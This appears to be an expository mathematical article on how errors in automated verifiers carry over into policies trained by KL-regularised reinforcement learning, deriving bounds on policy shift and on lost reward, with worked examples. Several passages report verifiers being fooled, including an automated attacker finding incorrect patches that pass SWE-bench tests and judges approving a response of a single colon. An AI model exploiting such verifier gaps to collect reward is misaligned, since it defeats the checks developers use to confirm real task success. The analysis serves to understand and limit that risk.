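# How Errors in a Verifier's Reward Carry Over into the Trained Policy, and What Limits the Loss in True Reward

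## Training against a verifier and the policy it aims at

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model answers a prompt, a verifier checks the answer, and training raises the probability of answers that pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as the newest of three methods used at this later stage, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences. Developers apply it mainly to mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. But verifiers make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever they accept. How far a mistake carries over into the trained model depends on the objective that training maximises. For the standard objective, the maximum has an exact formula.

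A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x, where an answer is the whole response, including any reasoning before the final line. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). The true reward, r(x,y), is the score the designer wants an answer to have. The verifier reward, r̃(x,y), is the score the verifier gives it, and training uses only the verifier reward.

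### A mathematics prompt and a coding prompt

Suppose the prompt is "A bag holds 12 red balls and 24 blue ones. What is the probability of drawing a red ball?" and the answer key has 1/3. The reward the designer wants, r, is 1 for any answer equal to one third and 0 for anything else. The verifier extracts the final answer from the text, cleans up its notation and compares it with the key. Each of these steps can go wrong. For example, 12/36 is correct, but Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, cites a checker that marks it wrong against 1/3.

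Xin also measured how common such rejections are by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and running four widely used verifiers on the results. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, white space and punctuation accounted for 93% of the wrongful rejections, so a correct answer could lose the reward because of a full stop at the end. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of "f(x)=2x", which a verifier can reject because the reference answer is "f(x) = 2 x", and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) adds the example of answers that state their units differently from the reference.

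A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. One of Xin's four verifiers accepts 10,001 when the answer key has 10,000, because it tolerates a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

Now suppose the prompt is a coding task, "Write a function that returns the largest number in a list." The true reward is 1 if the program is right on every valid input. Nobody can run the program on every input, so the verifier runs a handful of tests. A common choice is to give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, which Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) call the all-pass reward in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. Suppose a program starts with 0 as the largest number and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It correctly returns 7 for the list 3, 7, 2 but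 incorrectly returns 0 for the list −5, −2. If no test contains a list of only negative numbers, the verifier's reward r̃ is 1 and the true reward r is 0.

Such gaps are common in test suites that people train on. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small coding model and found that 15.3% of those passing the original tests failed a larger suite of about 105 tests per problem. The larger suite also differs from the true reward. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward during one set of training runs but failed the larger suite, and could confirm only about half as wrong. Some of the rest failed because an extra test was faulty.

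Verifiers differ in which kind of error they make more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that rule-based mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers and unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as judges tend to accept too much, though not all do. On the MATH-500 problem set, one such judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, against 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi also point out that the designer chooses what counts as the true reward. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

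### The objective and its exact optimum

A model that maximised its score and nothing else could drift far from ordinary language. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) when answers come from P; it is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, which the notation can then leave out, the objective is

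J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward. The temperature β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) credits this objective to Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2019). J is the regularised value of a policy. In practice, only the verifier reward r̃ is available, so training optimises J̃, which is J with r̃ in place of r. The same algebra applies to both.

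It takes three steps to find the best policy. The first is to write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β·log exp(r(y)/β), so that it fits inside the KL term:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets, except that the bracketed quantity does not sum to 1. The second step repairs that. Let Z be its sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), and define

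π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is a proper probability distribution, and the bracket equals Z·π*(y). The third step is to substitute it. The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant, which leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, so J has a unique maximum of β·log Z at π = π*. This π* is the Boltzmann policy, which reweights each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by β. The argument requires bounded rewards, so that Z is finite. It also requires that π give probability only to answers that π_ref can produce, since the penalty is otherwise infinite. An answer with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

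Subtracting J(π) from the maximum gives a second result, the value identity:

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove both results in this way in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains the same two results. The identity is exact and holds for any policy π. Its KL term averages over answers drawn from π rather than from the optimum π*, so the penalty is largest when π puts substantial probability on answers that π* makes very unlikely.

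Replacing the true reward r with the verifier's reward r̃ changes the optimal policy to π̃(y), proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r̃(y)/β). Setting π = π̃ in the value identity shows that training on r̃ instead of r reduces regularised value by β·KL(π̃‖π*). This loss depends on how r̃ differs from r, and the simplest assumption is that they differ by at most a fixed amount for every y.

### A worked example

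If π_ref answers the prompt about the bag of balls correctly with probability 0.1, the odds of a correct answer (its probability divided by that of a wrong answer) are 1/9. A verifier that makes no mistakes gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged. The odds therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 that factor is exp(5), about 148, which raises the odds to about 16.5 and the probability of a correct answer to 0.94.

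| Temperature β | Factor on the odds, exp(1/β) | Probability of a correct answer under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

Rejection sampling can also draw from π* without any training, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe. It draws an answer from π_ref and keeps it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the example, it keeps every correct answer and keeps each wrong one with probability exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Out of 1,000 draws, about 100 are correct and all are kept. About 900 are wrong and about 6 of them are kept, so about 94% of the kept answers are correct.

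The remaining 6% error is optimal under the regularised objective, because eliminating it would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. A policy that always answered correctly would have an expected reward of 1, but its KL divergence from π_ref would be log 10, so its regularised value would be 1 − 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.539. The Boltzmann policy reaches 0.551. The difference of 0.012 matches the value identity, which gives 0.2 × log(1/0.943).

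The optimal policy also depends on the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum can raise an answer's probability under π_ref by at most a factor of exp(1/β). If the reference policy were correct in only one attempt in a thousand, the optimum at β = 0.2 would be correct with probability 0.13 rather than 0.94.

Suppose next that the verifier adds 0.3 to the score of every answer to this prompt. Each weight π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) grows by the factor exp(0.3/β), and so does their sum Z. The factor cancels and π* stays where it was. The regularised value of every policy rises by 0.3, which leaves their order unchanged. As both Shu and colleagues and Yamashita and colleagues note, the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. A verifier that is too generous by the same amount to all answers therefore does no harm to the optimum. What does count becomes visible on comparing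 two answers, y and y′:

log[π*(y)/π*(y′)] = log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β.

Rewards affect the odds between two answers only through their difference divided by the temperature β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Whether a reward error is small therefore depends on β. If a verifier scores one of two equally good answers 0.1 too high, the odds shift toward that answer by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.2 and 148 at β = 0.02.

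### Where the formula comes from

The formula takes its name from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability of a state from its energy and the temperature. Here the negative of the reward takes the place of energy. Shu and colleagues trace the mathematics to a variational formula that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published in 1975. They trace its use in decision-making to maximum-entropy control, the study of agents that balance reward against the randomness of their actions.

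The formula became familiar in language models through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can then train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without first fitting a separate reward model.

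### How training approaches the optimum

Nobody can compute π* for a real language model by listing all answers. RLVR approaches it through policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly sample answers from the current policy, score them with the verifier, and adjust the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the verifier's scores give no signal. For a model that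 is right one time in ten, this happens in 43% of groups of eight.

This loop does not lead exactly to π*, partly because calculating the KL divergence over whole answers would take too much computation, so training estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined four ways of doing this and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. It subtracts the estimate from the reward, as PPO does. GRPO puts a different estimate in the loss function, so it does not optimise the stated objective. In training runs on mathematics problems with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the version with the correct gradient gave better results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a fix that keeps GRPO's estimate of the penalty but takes the gradient from another estimator.

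Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the policy GRPO settles on, ignoring its limit on the size of each update. This policy no longer reweights π_ref exponentially. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective temperature. As the policy grows more certain, its rewards vary less, and the penalty loses weight relative to the reward. For the example above, with β = 0.2, their equations give a probability of a correct answer of about 0.97 for very large groups and 0.82 for groups of two, compared with 0.94 from the Boltzmann formula. Removing the division and correcting the penalty restores the exponential form. The differences are moderate, and in all three cases the policy moves towards what the verifier accepts.

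Shu and colleagues train toward the policy in the formula more directly. They sample answers from π_ref once, weight each by exp(r/β)/Z with Z estimated from the same samples, and fine-tune the model on the weighted answers. In single runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, their method scored 61.96% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 61.37% for GRPO. The method cannot raise the probability of a correct answer that never appeared in the sample, however long the fine-tuning lasts.

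Some developers drop the penalty. Zhang, for instance, ran GRPO with β = 0 and no reference model, so the Boltzmann formula no longer describes the target. Even with a penalty, a real run ends after a limited number of steps and uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so it produces some policy other than π*. The value identity still applies to that policy. If training in the example stopped when the model was correct half the time, its regularised value would be 0.398, which is 0.153 below the optimum, and β·KL(π‖π*) is also 0.153.

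## How far a bounded reward error moves the optimal policy

Suppose the verifier's score for an answer is never more than ε away from the true reward, so that |r̃(y) − r(y)| ≤ ε for every answer y to a prompt. A judge that grades solutions on a scale from 0 to 1, and never misses the right grade by more than a tenth, satisfies this with ε = 0.1. The constant has to cover every answer the model could give, including answers that π_ref produces once in a billion samples. Under this assumption, Shu and colleagues prove that

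|log[π̃(y)/π*(y)]| ≤ 2ε/β for every y.

The policy π* is optimal for the true reward, and π̃ is optimal for the verifier's reward. The verifier's errors can raise or lower an answer's probability by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β) in π̃ compared with π*.

### The proof

Write Δ(y) = r̃(y) − r(y) for the error on answer y, and let Z̃ be the normalising sum Z with r̃ in place of r. Dividing the formula for π̃ by the formula for π* cancels the reference policy and leaves

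π̃(y)/π*(y) = exp(Δ(y)/β) · Z/Z̃.

The first factor is the direct effect of the error on y. Since Δ(y) lies between −ε and ε, this factor lies between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β).

The second factor, Z/Z̃, depends on the errors on all the answers. Z̃ is the sum over y of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(Δ(y)/β), which is Z with each term multiplied by exp(Δ(y)/β), a number between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). The ratio Z̃/Z therefore lies in the same range, and so does its inverse, Z/Z̃. The product of the two factors is then between exp(−2ε/β) and exp(2ε/β), which proves the result.

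An answer can therefore gain probability both because the verifier scored it too high and because the verifier scored other answers too low. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.2, each effect alone can multiply its probability by up to 1.65, and the two together by up to 2.72.

The same reasoning applies to groups of answers. In the example of the bag of balls, π_ref is right one time in ten, and at β = 0.2 the optimum for the true reward is right with probability 0.94, or odds of 16.5 to 1. An error of at most 0.1 can lower the weight of each correct answer by a factor of 1.65 and raise the weight of each wrong one by the same factor. The odds of a correct answer then fall to 6.1 to 1 at worst, and its probability to 0.86. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.1 to every wrong one produces this worst case.

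### A sharper bound on total variation

The bound on the ratio applies to one answer at a time, while total variation distance (TV) measures how much the policy changes overall. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that π̃ and π* give to the same set of answers. Shu and colleagues derive TV ≤ tanh(ε/β) from the first result. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and approaches 1 when x is large.

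This bound is valid but looser than it needs to be, because it uses only the fact that the log-ratio lies between −2ε/β and 2ε/β, an interval of width 4ε/β. The log-ratio equals Δ(y)/β minus log(Z̃/Z), and the second term is the same for every answer. Since Δ(y)/β varies by at most 2ε/β across answers, the log-ratio for any one verifier also varies by at most 2ε/β, half the width of the interval used in the bound.

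Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove the inequality that this observation calls for. If the log-ratio of two distributions covers an interval of width w, their total variation distance is at most tanh(w/4). With w = 2ε/β this becomes

TV(π̃, π*) ≤ tanh(ε/(2β)).

A short argument shows where the tanh comes from. Take any set of answers, and let p be its probability under π* and q its probability under π̃. The log-ratio of an answer inside the set exceeds that of an answer outside it by at most w, so going from π* to π̃ multiplies the odds of the set by at most exp(w). Solving for q gives

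q ≤ p·exp(w) / (1 − p + p·exp(w)).

The gap between the largest possible q and p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. The gap is widest at p = 1/(1 + exp(w/2)), where the largest possible q is 1 − p and the gap is 1 − 2p, which equals tanh(w/4).

Two answers are enough to reach the bound. Suppose a prompt has only the answers A and B, which are equally good, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.27. Because their rewards are equal, π* is the same as π_ref. Now suppose the verifier scores A too high by 0.1 and B too low by 0.1, with β = 0.1. The odds of A grow by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.73. This change of 0.46 equals the bound, tanh(0.5), so no smaller bound could hold for all verifiers with this ε.

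In this example A became only 2.7 times as likely, while the ratio bound allows 7.4. The ratio comes close to the bound only when the verifier overrates a rare answer by ε and underrates every other answer by ε. The normalising sum is then multiplied by almost exp(−ε/β), because the rare answer contributes very little to it. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 54.6. An answer with probability 0.001 under π* becomes 51.8 times as likely, and one with probability 0.0001 becomes 54.3 times as likely. The ratio never reaches the limit, because the overrated answer always adds a little to the sum. A large ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a large change in the policy as a whole. The answer that starts at 0.1% rises to 5.2%, and the total variation distance is about 0.05.

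### Why the temperature matters

The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.1 at four temperatures.

| Temperature β | ε/β | Largest probability ratio, exp(2ε/β) | TV bound of Shu and colleagues, tanh(ε/β) | Sharper TV bound, tanh(ε/(2β)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.9×10⁸ | nearly 1 | 0.9999 |

The verifier is equally accurate in all four rows, but its errors barely change the optimal policy at β = 1 and can change it almost entirely at β = 0.01. The bounds depend only on the ratio ε/β, because multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

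Raising the temperature β reduces the effect of the verifier's errors, but it also weakens the useful part of the reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the bag of balls is right only 23% of the time. Correctness multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), and the verifier's errors can divide those odds by at most exp(2ε/β). Lowering β increases both factors, but on a log scale the largest possible distortion is always 2ε times the effect of correctness, or a fifth of it when ε = 0.1.

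The policy can also move further than the β in a training configuration suggests, because some developers train in rounds and use the result of each round as the reference policy for the next. Shu and colleagues show that K exact rounds at temperature β produce the same policy as a single round at temperature β/K, starting from the original reference. If the verifier repeats the same errors in each round, the bound on the log-ratio grows to 2Kε/β. Ten rounds at β = 1 then have the bound in the second row of the table, although a single round has the bound in the first.

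### The same inequality in differential privacy

The ratio bound is older than its use for language models. Differential privacy studies how to publish results from personal data without revealing much about any one person. One of its basic tools is the exponential mechanism, which *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) traces to *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar). The mechanism uses the data to score each possible outcome, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/c), where c is a constant.

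The exponential mechanism from differential privacy picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(score/β), which makes it a Boltzmann policy with a uniform reference. Adding or removing one person's data shifts each score by a limited amount, just as a verifier's error shifts each reward. If no score moves by more than ε, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). In privacy research, this bound is the guarantee that an observer who sees the outcome learns little about whether a given person's data was used.

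Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, apply the result to language models. Their method draws many answers from a base model, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each answer's reward, and returns the answer with the highest total. As the number of answers grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches the Boltzmann policy, with the scale of the noise as its temperature β. The method is meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Here r and r̃ are the rewards from models trained with and without one person's data. If that person's data can change any reward by at most 0.1 and the noise has scale 0.1, then including the data makes any answer at most 7.4 times as likely, as in the second row of the table.

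In privacy research, Dong and colleagues explain that the factor of two allows for a change in the normalising sum, and that it is unnecessary when one more person's data can move the scores in only one direction. The same applies to a verifier that is sometimes too generous but never too harsh. Its errors lie between 0 and ε, so the log-ratio covers an interval of width ε/β instead of 2ε/β. The interval must still contain zero because two sets of probabilities that each sum to 1 cannot differ in the same direction everywhere, as Rogers and Steinke (2021) point out in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*. Hence no answer becomes more than exp(ε/β) times as likely, and the bound on total variation falls to tanh(ε/(4β)).

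### Errors of the same size with different effects

The spread of the errors across answers, meaning the largest error minus the smallest, therefore limits the shift. Half the spread can replace ε in every bound so far. Dong and colleagues give an example in which adding a term that is the same for all outcomes raises a score's largest possible change from 1 to 11 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

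An error that is the same for every answer has zero spread, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. Real verifiers are unlikely to be that regular, but the correction still helps with a verifier that mostly scores answers too high. If it adds between 0.25 and 0.35 to every score, then ε is 0.35, and at β = 0.1 the original bound on the probability ratio is about 1,100. Replacing ε with half the spread, 0.05, lowers the bound to about 2.7.

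A verifier can also err by rescaling the reward, which is equivalent to changing the temperature β. Suppose it halves every score, giving 0.5 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The optimal policy at β = 0.2 is then the one the true reward would give at β = 0.4, and in the example its probability of a correct answer drops from 0.94 to 0.58. If the verifier instead multiplies every score by 1.5, the probability rises to 0.995. The largest error is 0.5 in both cases, but the second verifier makes the policy more accurate than the true reward would. That policy is still suboptimal under the regularised objective, because at β = 0.2 the added penalty for moving away from π_ref outweighs the gain in accuracy.

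The bounds also don't depend on whether the verifier still ranks the answers correctly. In the example below, π_ref gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and β = 0.05. In both rows, the verifier scores A 0.1 too low and B 0.1 too high.

| Effect of the error | True rewards of A and B | Verifier rewards of A and B | Probability of A under π* | Probability of A under π̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
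| Reverses their order | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Narrows the gap | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |

The odds of A fall by a factor of 55 in both rows. In the first row, where the error reverses the order of the two answers, the total variation distance is 0.76, the most that the sharper bound permits. In the second, where the error only narrows the gap, the distance is below 0.02, because A's odds were so high to begin with that the policy still chooses A nearly every time. Lowering the temperature widens the difference between the two cases. At β = 0.01, the policy in the first row almost always gives the wrong answer, while in the second row the errors lower A's probability by about two parts in a billion.

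An error of at most ε can reverse the order of two answers only if their true rewards differ by less than 2ε. If correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, a verifier with ε below 0.5 therefore ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Shu and colleagues show that if each answer in some set outscores each answer outside it by at least γ, the odds of the set grow by a factor of at least exp(γ/β). For the set of correct answers, the verifier's scores differ from those of wrong answers by at least 1 − 2ε, so γ can be set to that value. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a model that started out right one time in ten would be wrong at most about once in a million attempts after training.

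This is consistent with the table of bounds, which allows a total variation distance of 0.76 at the same temperature, because most of the change in the policy can happen among correct answers. If the verifier gives 1 to "1/3" and 0.9 to "12/36", and π_ref used the two forms equally often, the trained policy writes "1/3" in 88% of those cases. This changes the policy a lot without making its answers less correct. A bound on how far the policy moves is therefore not yet a bound on the loss in true reward.

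### Pass/fail verifiers

Everything so far relies on ε being reasonably small, which is plausible for a judge that gives graded scores. A pass/fail verifier is another matter. When the true reward and the verifier's reward can only be 0 or 1, each verdict is either exactly right or off by a full point. One wrong answer that the verifier reliably accepts is enough to make ε = 1 for that prompt, no matter how many thousands of others it judges correctly. (If its mistakes are random from one check to the next, the policy responds to the average verdict, whose error can be smaller.)

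In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study a fixed verifier of this kind, which accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. One such wrong answer is the faulty program for finding the largest number in a list, which passes because no test list contains only negative numbers.

Wrong answers that pass are easy to find. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests. They also cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Because ε is a maximum over all answers, that one answer sets it to 1, even if the reference policy almost never gives it.

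With ε = 1 the bounds exclude very little. If a verifier accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, the bounds at β = 0.2 allow a probability ratio of up to 22,026 and a total variation distance of up to 0.987, where the maximum possible distance is 1. If its only errors are accepting wrong answers, as Moya and colleagues assume, the spread of its errors is 1 instead of 2, and the limits fall to 148 and 0.85. At β = 0.05, the limits for a verifier with only this kind of error rise to 4.9×10⁸ and 0.9999.

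The actual shift can be anywhere below the limit. In the bag-of-balls example with β = 0.2, π_ref is correct one time in ten. Suppose the verifier accepts all correct answers and one wrong answer. If π_ref gives that wrong answer with probability 0.001, training on the verifier's reward raises the probability to 0.009, and the policy is still correct 93% of the time. If the accepted wrong answer is instead a common mistake, such as 1/2 (the ratio of red balls to blue), and π_ref gives it with probability 0.3, training raises the probability to 0.74, and the policy is correct only 25% of the time. Both verifiers have ε = 1 and accept exactly one wrong answer. The results differ because π_ref gives the second wrong answer much more often, and a bound on the largest error doesn't account for that frequency.

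## What the shift costs in true reward

Take the bag-of-balls prompt again, with a judge that gives 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.1 to every wrong one. At β = 0.2, the judge's errors lower the probability of a correct answer from 0.94 under π* to 0.86 under π̃. Expected true reward is therefore 0.08 lower than under π*, while regularised value is only 0.01 lower. The expected true reward of π̃ is still 0.76 higher than that of the reference policy, which is right one time in ten, and 0.14 lower than that of a policy that always answers correctly.

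"Loss" can mean at least four things here, and each has its own bound. In the table, E*[r], Ẽ[r] and E_ref[r] are the expected true rewards under π*, π̃ and π_ref, r_max is the highest true reward any answer can get, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards. B is the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2β).

| What π̃ loses | Definition | Bound under uniform error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised value, against π* | J(π*) − J(π̃) | B |
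| Expected true reward, against π* | E*[r] − Ẽ[r] | R·tanh(ε/(2β)) |
| Expected true reward, against π_ref | E_ref[r] − Ẽ[r] | B |
| Expected true reward, against the best answer | r_max − Ẽ[r] | B + β·log(1/π_ref(best answers)) |

### Loss in regularised value

This loss equals β·KL(π̃‖π*) by the value identity. Shu and colleagues show that it is at most 2ε. The log-ratio of π̃ to π* never exceeds 2ε/β, so its average under π̃, the KL divergence, is also at most 2ε/β. Multiplying by β gives the bound of 2ε.

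Another proof avoids the Boltzmann formula. Replacing r with r̃ changes the regularised value of any policy by at most ε, so J̃(π*) ≥ J(π*) − ε. Since π̃ maximises J̃, J̃(π̃) ≥ J̃(π*). The value of π̃ under J is at most ε lower than under J̃, so J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε. The proof also works when training is limited to the policies a particular network can represent, as long as π* and π̃ are the best policies in that set under J and J̃ respectively.

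This bound does not depend on the temperature β. With ε = 0.1, the regularised value falls by at most 0.2 even at β = 0.01, where the errors can change the optimal policy almost entirely.

At higher temperatures, the 2ε bound is far too loose. The proof counts the full ε twice, once for the errors on π*'s answers and once for the errors on π̃'s answers. But if the two policies are nearly the same, so are the errors on their answers, and most of the two terms should cancel. A better bound has to account for how far the policy moves.

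To do so, let the error grow gradually. Write Δ = r̃ − r as before, and for each λ between 0 and 1 let π_λ be the Boltzmann policy for the reward r + λΔ, with normalising sum Z_λ. This path starts at π* when λ = 0 and ends at π̃ when λ = 1. Averaging the log-ratio of π_λ to π* over answers from π_λ gives

KL(π_λ‖π*) = λ·m(λ)/β − log(Z_λ/Z),

where m(λ) is the mean of Δ under π_λ. Now differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative of log Z_λ is m(λ)/β, and the derivative of m(λ) is V(λ)/β, where V(λ) is the variance of Δ under π_λ. (Shu and colleagues derive the same two facts for the reward itself, which shows that expected reward can only rise as the temperature falls.) The first term therefore contributes m(λ)/β + λ·V(λ)/β², and the second takes away m(λ)/β. What remains is λ·V(λ)/β². The divergence is zero at the start of the path, so integrating along it and multiplying by β gives

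J(π*) − J(π̃) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ λ·V(λ) dλ.

This formula is exact. Under the uniform bound, Δ lies in an interval of width 2ε, and no quantity confined to such an interval can have a variance above ε², the value it takes when half the probability sits at each end. The integral of λ from 0 to 1 is one half, so

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ ε²/(2β).

Halving the verifier's error cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the linear one. The bound is quadratic because J is flat at its maximum. An error of size ε shifts the log-odds between answers by an amount of order ε/β, and near the maximum the loss in J grows with the square of that shift.

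The two bounds are equal at temperature β = ε/4. The quadratic bound is smaller at higher temperatures, and the linear bound is smaller at lower ones. The last column of the table gives the largest loss that any verifier with ε = 0.1 can cause.

| Temperature β | Linear bound, 2ε | Quadratic bound, ε²/(2β) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
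| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.123 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.160 |

The worst verifier overrates one set of answers by ε and underrates all the others by ε. The loss depends on how probable the overrated set was under π*. At the most harmful probability, the loss is β·(c − 1 − log c), where c = w/(1 − exp(−w)) and w = 2ε/β. This expression approaches ε²/(2β) at high temperatures and 2ε as β goes to zero, so each bound is tight at its own end of the range. Where the two bounds are equal, the true worst case is a little over 60% of their shared value.

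We can also replace ε here with half the spread of the errors. The errors of a verifier that is never too harsh have a spread of at most ε, so training with it loses at most ε or ε²/(8β) in regularised value, whichever is smaller.

### The quadratic bound in bandit theory

A bound similar to the quadratic one appears in research on how much data a learner needs. In a contextual bandit, a learner receives a prompt, gives one answer and sees a noisy reward for that answer only. It fits a reward function to the data so far, then uses the Boltzmann policy for that function. Like a verifier, the fitted function has some error, so we can again ask how much that error reduces regularised value.

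Older analyses used the linear argument, in which the loss is proportional to the error. The error of a fitted reward typically shrinks like 1/√n with the number of samples n, so keeping the loss to at most δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/δ². If the loss is instead proportional to the squared error divided by β, about 1/(βδ) samples are enough. Ignoring constants, at β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 this reduces the number of samples from a million to ten thousand.

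Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved the faster rate in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their central lemma bounds the loss in regularised value by 1/β times the squared reward error, averaged over answers from some policy on the path between π* and π̃. With a uniform error this gives ε²/β, twice the bound above, because they use the steepest point on the path where the integral takes an average. They also proved that any method needs at least the smaller of 1/(βδ) and 1/δ² samples to reach a target loss δ, up to constants and a factor for the size of the class of candidate reward functions. The KL penalty therefore reduces the data needed only when δ is small compared with β.

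Their learner works in two stages. It first samples answers from π_ref, fits a reward function by least squares and computes the Boltzmann policy for it. Then it samples more answers from that policy and fits again to all the data. The first stage must collect enough answers to bring the fitted reward within β of the true reward on every answer, which is the uniform error condition with ε = β. Once this condition holds, the policies along the path differ from the sampling policy by at most a factor of exp(4) on any answer, so an error that is small on the sampled answers is also small on the answers that matter for the loss.

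This relies on two assumptions. The true reward must belong to the class of functions the learner can fit (realisability). π_ref must also cover the answers well, meaning that two candidate reward functions that agree closely on the answers π_ref usually produces must not disagree wildly on a rare one. The coverage coefficient measures this, and the first stage gets longer as the coefficient grows. The uniform condition therefore takes longer to reach when π_ref rarely produces some kind of answer.

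Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption but kept realisability. Their learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any answer whose reward is uncertain given the data, so that with high probability the estimate is never below the true reward. When errors are never negative, the mean squared error along the path is largest at its end, the policy the learner is currently using. Errors then matter only on answers the learner is likely to give, and giving those answers produces the data that correct the errors. The total loss over T rounds, called the regret, grows only with the logarithm of T, compared with √T in earlier analyses.

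The paper also explains where those analyses lost precision. They split the loss into an error under π*, an error under the learner's policy and the difference J̃(π*) − J̃(π̃), then dropped the difference because it is never positive, as in the proof of the 2ε bound. By the value identity, this difference equals −β·KL(π*‖π̃), so dropping it removes the effect of the KL penalty.

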